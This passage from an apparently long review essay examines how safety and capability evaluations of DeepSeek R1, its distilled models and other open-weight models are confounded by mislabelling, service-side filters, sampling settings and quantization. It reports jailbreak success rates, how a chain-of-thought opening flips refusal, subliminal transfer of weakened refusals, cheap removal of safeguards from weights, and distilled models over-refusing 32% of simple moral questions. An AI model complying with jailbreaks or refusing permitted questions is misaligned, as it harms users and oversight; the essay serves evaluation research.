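Evaluators sometimes make the opposite mistake and report a distilled model's result as if it were R1's. In late January 2025, days after R1's release, a team from Mondragon University and the University of Seville tested "DeepSeek-R1 (70b version)" against a beta version of OpenAI's o3-mini. The model they tested was the distilled Llama, since R1 has no 70B version. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025) gives the size in its abstract and explains that larger models would not run on the team's hardware. But it refers to DeepSeek-R1 in its title, findings and conclusion, and describes the 70B model as the second largest in DeepSeek's series.

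The team used 1,260 unsafe prompts, three for each combination of 14 topics, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques. GPT-3.5 labelled the replies, and the researchers read every reply it marked unsafe or uncertain. They confirmed that 151 replies from the distilled Llama (12.0%) and 15 from o3-mini (1.2%) were unsafe. They did not read the replies marked safe, so both figures may be too low.

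The two figures also come from different kinds of system. OpenAI's interface rejected 565 of the prompts (44.8%), apparently before they reached o3-mini, and the team counted each rejection as a safe reply. The distilled Llama ran locally with no such filter. Of the 695 prompts that reached o3-mini, about 2.2% produced an unsafe reply. To match the Llama's total, o3-mini would have had to answer 24% of the blocked prompts unsafely. That seems unlikely given its low rate on the rest, but the blocked prompts were probably the most blatant ones, and how o3-mini would have answered them is unknown. Arrieta and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed OpenAI's whole system and not o3-mini alone.

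The Llama model's settings further limit what the result applies to. The team ran it in Ollama with the default settings, including a temperature of 0.8, which is above the range DeepSeek recommends. Replies were limited to 2,048 tokens, compared with 32,768 in DeepSeek's own tests of R1. The team was also probably running a quantized build, because a 70B model takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and their graphics card had 48. The 12% is a reasonable estimate of how often someone who installed the 70B model in Ollama that week would have got an unsafe reply to prompts like these. Comparing it with 1.2% is fair for a person deciding between that installation and OpenAI's service. Neither number is evidence about the 671-billion-weight R1, whether people run it themselves or use it through DeepSeek's website.

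The label has already misled other researchers. Zhang and colleagues' companion paper, which does test the full R1, cites Arrieta and colleagues among the groups that tested "the safety of DeepSeek-R1" and confirmed its vulnerabilities.

### What passes from teacher to distilled model

Several studies have looked inside distilled models for traces of the teacher. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied the distilled Llama 8B and Qwen 7B, along with two reasoning models from other developers. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before replying, and they looked for the point in it that determines whether the model will refuse. They collected 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts and sampled five chains of thought for each, with five replies per chain. For some prompts, the distilled Llama refused after one chain of thought and complied after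 another, and the first sentence of the chain was often enough to determine which it did.

The team then supplied the first sentence of the chain of thought and let the model continue 15 times. In one example, the request was for instructions on identity theft. When the chain of thought began by noting that someone was asking how to do this, the distilled Llama refused every time. When it began with the model trying to figure out how someone might do it, the Llama complied almost every time, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 1 is full compliance. The distilled Qwen scored 0.13 and 1.00 with the same two sentences. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models may have inherited the pattern from their shared teacher.

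The explanation is plausible because the two models were built on different companies' base models and share little except DeepSeek's samples. But the second sentence already starts on the task, so it might push any model towards compliance. Trying the same sentences on R1 and on models without distillation would help to distinguish these explanations. The two models also agree only partly, since a third opening, about how to educate someone on the crime, scored 0.18 in the Llama and 0.58 in the Qwen. Evaluators can learn little about these models from a single reply per prompt, because the next run may open with a different sentence.

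A distilled model also retains some behaviour from its starting model. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026), the R1 distilled models served as teachers. Each teacher read a harmful or harmless prompt with a written safety policy, then reasoned about it and answered. Pathmanathan and Huang filtered the answers, removed the policy and trained small Qwen, Llama and Gemma chat models on the rest. Larger teachers gave safer answers but did not reliably produce safer models. The teacher's safety score was therefore a poor guide to the new model's safety, even with training data made up of safety examples, unlike most of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples.

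Pathmanathan and Huang trace many of the remaining unsafe replies to the starting model. They sampled eight replies to each prompt and found that the unsafe ones were closer to what the model would have produced before the training, both in token probabilities and in internal activity. They then selected the reply whose internal activity least resembled the starting model's. On three sets of attack prompts, this filter cut the rate of successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35%, but it also reduced general ability somewhat. The filter's success is stronger evidence of a link to the starting model than the correlation alone. It also suggests that two models distilled from one teacher can fail on different prompts, because each reverts to behavior from its own earlier training.

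Some behaviours can also get worse while others improve in the same set of models. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared distilled models with chat models on six kinds of behaviour. The distilled models agreed with stereotypes more often under a neutral prompt, in 10.5% of replies against 4.9%. They also refused to answer 32% of simple moral questions that they should have answered, against 0.5% for the chat models. But they protected personal data better. When the prompt included examples that encouraged leaks, they disclosed the data in 50% of cases, against 97% for the chat models. The two groups barely differed in toxic language.

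These comparisons have the same flaw as China Unicom's, but worse. Kini and colleagues compare the distilled Qwen 1.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but DeepSeek built the distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. Some of the differences may come from that specialisation. Their results still show that a distilled model can look safer or less safe than a chat model depending on the behaviour tested, so a safety score for one behaviour can't stand in for the others.

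### Political censorship

R1 censors its answers to some prompts on topics that are politically sensitive in China. Few other models do this, so the behaviour is easier to trace in a distilled model than refusals of harmful requests, which could come from many sources because most models refuse some. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts on these topics, first removing any that one of three American models flagged as unsafe and then keeping only those that R1 censored. In 97.3% of these cases R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to the Chinese government, and in the rest it refused outright. R1 censored its answers even when people ran the weights themselves, so the censorship doesn't depend on DeepSeek's website.

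Naseh and colleagues also studied the distilled models. Their prompt set contains only prompts that R1 censored, because they discarded the ones it answered. If R1's behaviour varies from run to run, even R1 would censor fewer than 100% of them on a second run. A fair comparison with a distilled model therefore requires running R1 again alongside it or using prompts that were not selected based on R1's responses.

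China Unicom's figures weakly suggest that the distilled models lost part of this habit. On "violation of values", the area that includes the question about the disputed reef, R1 scored 64.9%, while the five distilled models with seven billion weights or more scored between 82% and 91%. R1 may have scored lower because it recited official positions on questions where the distilled models picked an answer. The evidence is indirect, since the area covers more than politics and a model can choose the officially correct option without reciting anything.

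### Traits in unrelated data, and later distilled models

DeepSeek filtered its samples for correctness and readability. Even a filter for harmful content doesn't always keep a teacher's unwanted traits out of a distilled model. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's traits even when the text is unrelated to them, an effect they called subliminal learning.

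König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much passes on in this way. They weakened the refusals of two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, by altering their internal activity while they generated text. The altered models then answered 1,000 harmless prompts, and the team trained fresh copies of the same chat models on the answers. A control copy learned from the unaltered model's answers. The team defined the transfer ratio as

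τ = (*s* − *s*₀) / (*t* − *t*₀),

where *t* and *t*₀ are the rates at which the altered and unaltered teachers complied with harmful requests, and *s* and *s*₀ are the rates for the copies trained on their answers. A ratio of 0 means that nothing passed on, and 1 means that everything did.

With the strongest alteration, the Qwen teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests, up from 4%. The copy trained on its harmless answers complied with 60%, against 6% for the control, so τ = 54/88, or about 0.61. For Llama, τ reached 0.32, and the copy barely changed until the teacher was badly compromised. When the Llama teacher complied with 45% of requests, its copy complied with only 5%. These rates come from 100 test prompts and a single AI judge. The team also did not test a random alteration of the same size, which would show whether any disturbance of the teacher has this effect.

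This route probably matters little for R1's distilled models, because DeepSeek built R1 on its own base model and the distilled models on Qwen and Llama. König and colleagues started each copy from the same model as its teacher, and they note that earlier work suggests the effect may not occur between fundamentally different architectures. The risk is greater for a developer that distils one of its models into another of the same family, though the experiment used identical starting models, not just related ones.

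Alibaba has since distilled Qwen3-8B, one of the four models in Yamaguchi and colleagues' study, from the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B. Like R1's distilled models, Qwen3-8B had no reinforcement learning of its own. Unlike those models, it learned from the teacher's corrections to text that Qwen3-8B had generated, as well as from the teacher's own text. It refused harmful prompts more readily than the two R1 models in the study. This shows that a distilled model without reinforcement learning need not be weak at refusing, but the difference can't be attributed to the training method alone because the teachers and starting models also differed.

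Developers can also add refusals through further training. Zhang and colleagues trained R1 and all six distilled models on about 50,000 samples of safety instructions and reasoning examples. Refusals of risky questions rose by 18 points on average and identification of risky content by 11, with no significant loss in reasoning. The team wrote the safety samples to address some of the risks that the benchmark covers, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. They released the retrained models as separate downloads, with names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B-Safe. Someone looking for "R1 8B" can therefore find at least two models with the same architecture, similar mathematics scores and very different refusal rates.

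## From the developer's own service to the downloaded weights

On DeepSeek's website, software around R1 can withdraw the model's answers. The downloadable weights come without that software, so they are a variant of the system that a test of the website measures.

### DeepSeek's risk control system

DeepSeek describes its filter, which it calls a risk control system, in the safety appendix of *DeepSeek-R1*. After each round of conversation, the system compares the user's message with a list of keywords common in discussions of ethics and safety. It sends the message and R1's answer to DeepSeek-V3 in a review prompt only if a keyword matches. V3 then checks the exchange against eleven rules, on subjects such as illegal activity, hateful language, invented personal data and compliance with local laws and policies. The system uses V3's verdict to decide whether to retract the exchange.

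DeepSeek tested R1 with and without this system. For its in-house test, it wrote 20 Chinese questions on each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. For a harder version, it randomly combined these questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o labelled each reply as unsafe, safe or a rejection. "Safe" meant a relevant answer that acknowledged the risk, and "rejection" included anything the filter blocked. In a sample, GPT-4o's labels matched human labels more than 95% of the time.

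| Test | Unsafe, weights alone | Unsafe, with risk control | Rejected, weights alone | Rejected, with risk control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 25.2% | 8.5% | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| With jailbreak templates | 85.9% | 4.3% | 1.9% | 87.3% |

The filter makes R1 safer entirely by rejecting more. On plain questions, unsafe answers fell by 16.7 percentage points while rejections rose by 21.7, so the share of safe, relevant answers dropped from 69.2% to 64.2%. The filter must also have blocked some acceptable answers.

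The risk control filter also changes how R1 compares with other models. On plain questions, R1's weights alone gave more unsafe answers than any of the other five models in the test. With the filter, R1 was slightly safer than all four models from other companies, the best of which was OpenAI's o1 at 9.0% unsafe. Crime was R1's safest category with the filter, at 6.6% unsafe, but its second worst without it, at 28.9%, so DeepSeek's comment that R1 does exceptionally well on crime is true only of its service.

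Two models can also score similarly behind the same filter when their weights behave very differently. Under jailbreak prompts, V3 gave unsafe answers 2.3% of the time and R1 4.3% with risk control, compared with 36.4% and 85.9% without it. The filtered results are therefore of almost no use to anyone choosing which of the two to run on their own servers.

On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, R1's safety score was 89.3% with risk control and 35.0% without, with GPT-4o again as the judge. DeepSeek attributes much of R1's trouble on this test to copyright, such as requests for song lyrics, so the lower score does not mean that R1 helped with 65% of dangerous requests. The score without risk control rose to 58.0% when DeepSeek hid R1's chain of thought, so whether a host shows the reasoning can also matter.

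DeepSeek also reports average scores across six public benchmarks of 95.0% with risk control and 85.9% without it. These averages are consistent only if both use the same scores for the other five benchmarks, so the second is little evidence of how the weights alone would do on those five.

### Which way the error runs

A filter that only withdraws answers can't create unsafe ones, so the direction of the error is predictable. Let *u* be the share of prompts on which the weights give an unsafe answer, and *c* the share of those answers that the filter catches. The service's unsafe rate is then

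*u* × (1 − *c*).

DeepSeek's figures imply that *c* was about 0.66 on plain questions and 0.95 under jailbreak prompts. Applying the service's results to the weights would therefore understate the unsafe rate by a factor of about three on plain questions and twenty under jailbreak prompts. Because *c* varies so much with the prompts, no fixed correction can convert the service's results into results for the weights.

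DeepSeek doesn't report how many answers each step of the filter caught, so the reason for the difference is uncertain. Jailbreak templates may contain more of the listed keywords. The first rule in the review prompt also tells V3 to watch for jailbreaks.

The reverse mistake, applying results for the weights to the service, makes the service look more dangerous and less likely to refuse than it is. A company that read the results for the weights and then bought access to the filtered service would expect it to reject about 6% of such questions, but it would reject 27%. For a regulator, this is the safer of the two mistakes, though it could lead to restrictions on a service that would have passed.

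Testing for dangerous abilities through an input filter like o3-mini's also makes the weights look safer than they are, because every request the filter blocks counts as the model failing the task.

Evaluators also cannot assume that a developer's own interface has an effective filter. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through the company's official programming interface (API). The model refused every direct request for harmful help, but their attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time. A filter as effective as the one in DeepSeek's R1 tests would have stopped most of those answers, so either the API had no such filter or the attacks got past it. In both cases, R1's 4.3% would have been a very poor guide.

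### What outside evaluators ran

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, has tested several Chinese open-weight models. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud GPUs with DeepSeek's recommended settings, including temperature, context length and system prompt. It first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, the science test, to rule out configuration errors.

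On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's it was about eight months behind. The check mattered because a badly configured copy could have produced the same gap. The matching GPQA score makes that less likely.

It doesn't rule the explanation out, though. CAISI's score for V4 Pro has a standard error of about two points, so a fault that lowered the score by three points could easily go unnoticed. The test, GPQA, consists of multiple-choice questions, while several of the benchmarks on which V4 trailed require long sessions with tools. A broken tool-call parser could lower those scores without affecting GPQA. V4 also trailed on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where a parser fault is a less likely cause.

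CAISI describes its method most fully in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using an API from Z.ai or another provider. It warns that tests through those APIs might give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations". CAISI chose the FP8 version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to users. It then reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, partly to check that quantization had not significantly reduced the model's ability. The model's scores on CAISI's mathematics benchmarks were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

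To measure the most the leading American models could do, CAISI tested versions with their system-level safeguards switched off. When it measured safeguards, it left those systems on, to match what the public gets, and ran the Chinese models with no added filter, to match what someone hosting them would get. Much like the test of o3-mini against the distilled Llama, the safeguard results compare American services with Chinese weights, so they can't show which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably.

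GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that required developing working exploits for software flaws, so refusals probably did not lower its score on that benchmark much.

CAISI treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only prompts. Whoever hosts the weights can also edit the model to remove its refusals, however well it resists jailbreaks. Outsiders can't do this while a model stays on its developer's servers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

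There is less evidence for earlier models. In September 2025, CAISI published results for R1, V3.1 and R1-0528, an updated R1. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran the weights locally rather than through the developers' APIs. That would explain why the 94% is close to DeepSeek's own result for R1 without risk control and far from its result with risk control.

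CAISI (2025) then tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Its published summary doesn't name the servers or the serving method, but it refers to the DeepSeek report for methodology. So CAISI probably ran the downloaded weights again, but the summary doesn't confirm this.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, and CAISI evaluated Kimi K3 in July 2026, between its launch and the planned release of its weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the agencies ran only some of their tests because of the way K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall ability on a single benchmark. UK AISI planned to test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro once the weights were public. Until then, the results came from a hosted model,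 and anyone applying them to the downloaded weights had to assume that Moonshot's hosting made no difference.

### Cisco's test of R1

The best-known safety result for R1 came from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, soon after the model's release. The team drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench's 400 and ran an automated jailbreaking algorithm on each. It succeeded on all 50, though with a sample that small, the true success rate could be as low as about 94%. SecurityWeek reports success rates of 26% for o1 and between 36% and 96% for the other models, so the algorithm failed on only two prompts against the most vulnerable of them.

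In its post, Cisco calls the model it tested "DeepSeek R1" and doesn't give its size or host. One reader asked in the comments how many parameters the model had, and the page shows no reply. Cisco also suggests that distillation may have weakened R1's safeguards, although it describes distillation as the way DeepSeek made the smaller models. That explanation can be right only if Cisco tested a distilled model, in which case the post's headline is wrong.

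Cisco's 100% success rate suggests that it tested a model with no effective filter, since R1 gave unsafe answers to 4.3% of DeepSeek's jailbreak prompts with risk control and 85.9% without it. This evidence is weak, because Cisco's algorithm searched for an attack that worked on each prompt, whereas DeepSeek attached ready-made templates at random. The success rate also can't show whether Cisco tested the full R1 or a distilled copy. Cisco sampled at temperature 0, which is outside the range DeepSeek recommends for both the full R1 and its distilled copies.

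### Censorship in the weights and on the website

Political censorship can come from the weights, the website's filter or both. According to China Media Project's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* (2025), experts noticed when R1 came out that copies run on a normal computer answered questions about Tiananmen and Taiwan that the website refused. DeepSeek's review prompt, which includes a rule on local laws and policies, could make the website stricter. But a normal computer can't hold R1's 671 billion weights, so at least some of these copies were probably distilled models, which may explain part of the difference.

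Naseh and colleagues ran the full R1's weights without the website and found that the model still censored its answers. Consistent with this, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Ticong infers from the local setup that these patterns come from the model, not from a service filter. Moving R1 to a server in another country therefore removes the website's censorship but leaves the censorship in the weights.

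How much bias toward the Chinese Communist Party remains in the downloaded weights depends on the language. CAISI measured the share of party talking points that a model's answers agreed with, which for Kimi K2 Thinking was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. An English-only test would have missed most of the problem for Chinese-speaking users, whichever host they chose.

### Relying on these results at another host

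CAISI's ability scores for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 measure what the weights can do when someone serves them carefully. Customers of another host may get worse performance, as the effect of Z.ai's recommended prompt shows. But a government that wants to know what attackers could do with the weights can use the scores directly, since attackers can follow the developer's instructions as well as CAISI did.

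The jailbreak results also roughly carry over. DeepSeek, CAISI and Cisco used different prompts and judges, so their figures of 85.9%, 94% and 100% can't be ranked against one another. But all three support assuming that common jailbreaks work on R1 when the host adds no filter, and the first two are enough to support this without knowing what Cisco ran. Users should also assume that the model's censorship remains if the host has not retrained it, at least in the languages CAISI tested.

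R1's much better results with risk control apply only to DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek advises other hosts to add a similar system and published the full review prompt. However, it only described the keyword list, and a host may use a model other than V3 as the reviewer. A host that follows the advice will therefore have a new filter, with its own value of *c*, and will need to test it.

GLM-5.2's refusal results apply most directly to a host that serves the same FP8 weights with no filter or edits. The evidence is weaker for a host that uses another precision, because CAISI checked the effect of quantization only on a science test and a mathematics test and did not compare refusals between the FP8 and 16-bit versions.

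## What quantization does to a model's abilities

Most 8-bit copies would pass the kind of check CAISI ran on GLM-5.2. Quantizing a large model to four bits usually lowers its scores on common benchmarks by a point or two, but the losses can be much bigger for small models, on long documents and below four bits.

### From eight bits to three

Kurt's thirteen builds of Llama 3.1 8B are directly comparable because they share a starting file, a chat template and a set of tests. The tests cover school mathematics (GSM8K), following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), common sense and truthfulness. The table gives percentage scores for the original and five of the builds.

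| Build | Reduction in file size | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU | Average of all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | – | 77.6 | 78.9 | 63.5 | 69.5 |
| Q8_0 | 47% | 77.5 | 78.8 | 63.4 | 69.4 |
| Q5_0 | 65% | 79.1 | 80.1 | 63.2 | 69.9 |
| Q4_K_M | 69% | 77.4 | 79.1 | 62.4 | 69.2 |
| Q3_K_L | 73% | 74.1 | 79.1 | 62.3 | 68.8 |
| Q3_K_S | 77% | 68.3 | 73.9 | 59.3 | 65.5 |

The popular Q4_K_M format lowers scores by about a third of a point on average. The choice of format matters a great deal at three bits, where Q3_K_L loses 0.7 points and Q3_K_S loses four, with a drop of more than nine on GSM8K. Kurt warns against drawing conclusions from the 5-bit build that beat the original. The four 5-bit builds ranged from 75.7% to 79.1% on GSM8K, so a gap of a point or two between builds means little.

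*Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) reports less favourable results. Its quantized models declined by an average of 7.16% on GSM8K, which the paper describes as relatively minor compared with the losses on harder mathematics. Smaller models lost more under every quantization method tested.

### Long chains of reasoning

A reasoning model may write ten thousand tokens before it answers, which gives rounding errors more chances to do harm. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this on R1's distilled models and on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, using three mathematics tests, the science test GPQA-Diamond and the programming test LiveCodeBench. For the distilled Qwen models, the table shows the average score at 16 bits and the change in points after quantization.

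| Distilled model | 16-bit average | 8 bits, best method | 4-bit weights, AWQ / GPTQ | 3-bit weights, AWQ / GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 48.7 | +1.0 | −1.4 / −2.1 | −16.6 / −10.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 63.3 | +0.9 | −1.1 / +0.6 | −6.8 / −4.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 71.9 | +1.0 | −1.9 / −1.6 | −5.3 / −2.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 74.5 | +0.6 | −0.8 / −1.8 | −3.2 / −4.8 |

The 8-bit column slightly overstates how well quantized models perform, because it shows only the best result from two or three methods for each model. One of the omitted methods lowered the 1.5B model's score by 4.4 points. The 8-bit copies also round the model's intermediate results to eight bits, in addition to its weights. Even so, the table is good evidence that carefully made 8-bit and 4-bit copies keep most of a model's ability to reason at length.

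Losses on some individual tests are larger than the average loss. The 4-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen 32B lost 1.8 points overall but solved 64 of 120 AIME problems, compared with 74 for the original. Some of that difference may be chance, because the answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and so vary between runs. At three bits, the AWQ copy of the same model lost three points on programming, while the GPTQ copy lost nearly 14.

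For anyone worried about misuse, the comparison at equal file size matters more. A 3-bit AWQ copy of Qwen 32B and the 16-bit Qwen 7B both take up about 14.5 gigabytes, but the 32B copy scores about 16 points higher on LiveCodeBench. An evaluator who assumes that people with modest hardware can run only small models will underestimate what those people can do.

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) examines how the 3-bit copies fail. On MATH-500, the distilled Qwen 1.5B scored 85.6% at 16 bits and 47.0% as a 3-bit AWQ copy, close to the 48.8% that Liu and colleagues measured for such a copy. Its chains of thought grew from about 5,200 tokens at 16 bits to 23,400 at 3 bits. The researchers sorted the wrong answers with the help of GPT-5, after tuning its instructions until it agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time.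 In 139 of its 265 failures, the 3-bit copy had reached the correct answer and then abandoned it, which the original did 19 times.

The team also fed identical text to both versions and compared their probabilities for the next token. The versions differed most where the original was already unsure, and the most affected words were those that open a new line of reasoning, such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". The probabilities of tokens with mathematical content hardly changed. When the researchers made 50 of the reasoning words less likely, these errors fell by up to 58% in the 3-bit AWQ copy. Anyone who controls the inference engine could therefore recover some of the lost ability, so a poor score from a 3-bit copy is not a safe upper limit on what its users can get from it.

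Training can also recover ability at very low precision. *Right On Q* (2026) trained a 2-bit copy of Qwen3-4B on text it had generated itself. This copy had a higher average score over nine benchmarks than any 2-bit copy of Qwen3-8B made by the competing methods. The gains were largest on tests that need long answers, where small errors can compound.

### Long documents

Kurt's tests use short prompts, as do most others. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, gave five Llama and Qwen models inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and asked them for long pieces of writing. Averaged across all tasks, the models lost less than one point with the two 8-bit methods. With the 4-bit methods, they lost 1.8 points (AWQ), 2.7 (GPTQ) and 6.9 (NF4). The paper describes NF4 as the default 4-bit option in some widely used libraries.

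The largest drop was on a test in 26 languages that asks the model to find an item hidden in a long text or to report that there is none. An NF4 copy of Llama 3.1 70B fell by 59 points, while an NF4 copy of Qwen2.5 72B gained 0.6. Model size and number of bits don't explain the difference, since both were nearly the same. Testing only in English would also have missed much of the damage. On long texts, NF4 lowered scores by an average of 14 points in the widely used languages other than English, whereas no 4-bit method lowered English scores by more than 4.6.

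Even eight-bit quantization sometimes reduced a model's abilities. An eight-bit GPTQ copy of Llama 3.1 70B lost 11.1 points on questions about whole novels, although it showed no similar loss when it only had to find items in a text. Overall, the results support presuming that a model keeps its abilities at eight bits. At four bits, that presumption holds for short English tasks but is much weaker for long inputs.

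### Answers that change while the average holds

The average score can also stay flat while individual answers flip from right to wrong or wrong to right, as Dutta and colleagues described in 2024. They found the highest flip rates on GSM8K, where 12% to 30% of answers flipped in copies quantized to eight and four bits with the bitsandbytes library.

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, worked out how much an average can hide. They define *correctness agreement* as the share of questions that both versions answer correctly. If both have accuracy *a*, the agreement can lie anywhere between

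max(0, 2*a* − 1)  and  *a*.

Two versions that each score 60% may share all their correct answers or only a third of them, in which case they agree on only 20% of questions. Real copies stay far from that lower limit, at least under moderate compression. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (Saha, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) compared a 4-bit model that answers yes-or-no questions about pictures with its original. Accuracy barely changed, and 265 of 9,000 answers (about 3%) flipped. The model's underlying scores also shifted in a way that neither accuracy nor flips would have revealed. They moved towards the answers it gives when the picture is replaced by an average one, which suggests that it relied slightly less on the picture.

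The largest recent measurement for text models is *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026), the study of 802 altered copies that *One Model, Two Precisions* cites. Felicio gave each copy and its original the same text and checked at every position whether they preferred the same next token. The share of positions where they disagreed was close to the average total variation distance between their probabilities, with a median ratio of 1.05. If the average distance is 0.04, for example, the preferred token changes at roughly 4% of positions. At two bits, between 94% and 100% of the preferred tokens changed, so little of the original's behaviour can be left.

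Reports on quantized models more often give the *KL divergence*, another measure of how far a copy's probabilities are from the original's, which is zero when they match. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models under increasing amounts of noise and found that all kept their accuracy while the divergence stayed below 0.01. Felicio's 4-bit copies, made by plain rounding, had a median divergence of 0.108, more than ten times as much. The comparison is rough, because Felicio also shows that the same divergence can correspond to very different numbers of changed tokens in different texts. But it suggests that an ordinary 4-bit copy diverges too far from the original for the divergence alone to justify reusing the original's score.

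### Files that do not work

All these studies used builds that researchers made or chose with care, but most people download whatever a public registry offers. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 22 popular community files from Hugging Face and all 305 eligible files from 15 model lines in Ollama's official library. A file was eligible if it was no larger than eight gigabytes and its model could write code and followed instructions.

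Patodiya first tested each file on 15 easy Python tasks, then tested the worst performers on all 164 tasks in the HumanEval+ benchmark. Seven official files, or 2.3%, solved at most six tasks, and six of those files solved none. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit builds of models with at most four billion weights, and they made up about 15% of such builds in the library.

Patodiya rebuilt five of the files from the developers' weights and got exactly the same numbers, so the files were correct products of a standard recipe, not the faulty conversions that an earlier version of the study had blamed. They had not been calibrated with an importance matrix, which llama.cpp can optionally use to guide its rounding. Adding one raised the 2-bit build of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B from zero tasks to between 106 and 113. It partly restored two of the model's three 3-bit builds and barely helped the third. However,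 the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B still worked when quantized with the same uncalibrated recipe.

This weakens the argument that only badly made copies fail. The maker of these files had followed a procedure that the tool allows and that works on a sibling model. Some of the failures were not obvious. When asked for a function, one build produced a fluent introduction, the function's name and a description of what it does, but no working code. Five of the files were still in the library, unchanged, two months after the first test.

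Two community files failed for a different reason. They contained no chat template, so Ollama used a generic one. With the right template, their scores rose from 16 and 18 tasks to 98 and 101. An evaluator who looked only at the original scores would have attributed the failures to quantization.

Patodiya proposes that registries screen every file with 15 tasks before publishing it. The tasks take about 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card. A file passes if it solves at least nine, unless it predicts ordinary text far worse than the 16-bit version does. Weaker files take the full benchmark, and the registry calibrates or withholds those that fail almost completely. None of the 66 sampled files that passed the screen was non-functional. But the screen can still miss serious damage. The 2-bit build of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B passed with 13 of the 15 tasks but solved only 10 of 49 others, compared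 with 28 for a 4-bit build.

### Words a model can write but not define

Quantization can damage a model's abilities while leaving its writing fluent. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested 216 files covering 27 small models, from 0.35 to 14 billion weights, on 429 rare English words. Each model had to use each word in a short text and, separately, define it in one sentence. A program compared the definitions with a list of accepted synonyms. As a check, two AI judges also graded all 98,409 definitions.

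At two bits, Phi-3, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2.5-3B collapsed on both tasks. Patodiya's broken files include one from Phi-3.5 and four from the coding version of Qwen2.5-3B, so two different tests found failures in the same or closely related models. The models with fewer than two billion weights kept writing but lost between 20% and 67% of the definitions they had given correctly before. Granite-4.0-H-1B, for example, included the requested word in 91% of its texts at 16 bits and 89% at two, while its correct definitions fell from 84% to 48%. Its 2-bit build wrote that "dirge" was not an official English word, but also wrote about taking a dirge through Europe.

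Defining a word is harder than repeating one, so quantization might damage definitions first. To rule out difficulty as the explanation, Singh and colleagues also tested eleven of the models on 100 common words. In six of the eight smallest, quantization damaged definitions of rare words significantly more than definitions of common ones. Most models above three billion weights lost little at two bits, and the Q4_K_M builds showed no significant loss in any model with at least a billion weights.

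The publisher of a build matters too. Ollama's 2-bit build of Llama 3.2 1B lost 61% of its definitions, while Unsloth's lost 44%. Rounding may not explain the whole gap, since the two publishers' 16-bit files gave identical definitions for only 63 of the 429 words.

Perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, can identify a collapsed build, as Patodiya also found, but it is a poor guide to what a working build has lost. In the collapsed Qwen2.5-3B build, it rose from 9 to almost 22,000. But it rose by similar amounts in Qwen2.5-7B (45%) and Granite-4.0-H-1B (48%), even though Qwen2.5-7B lost 4% of its definitions and Granite-4.0-H-1B lost 44%.

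### Models released at four bits

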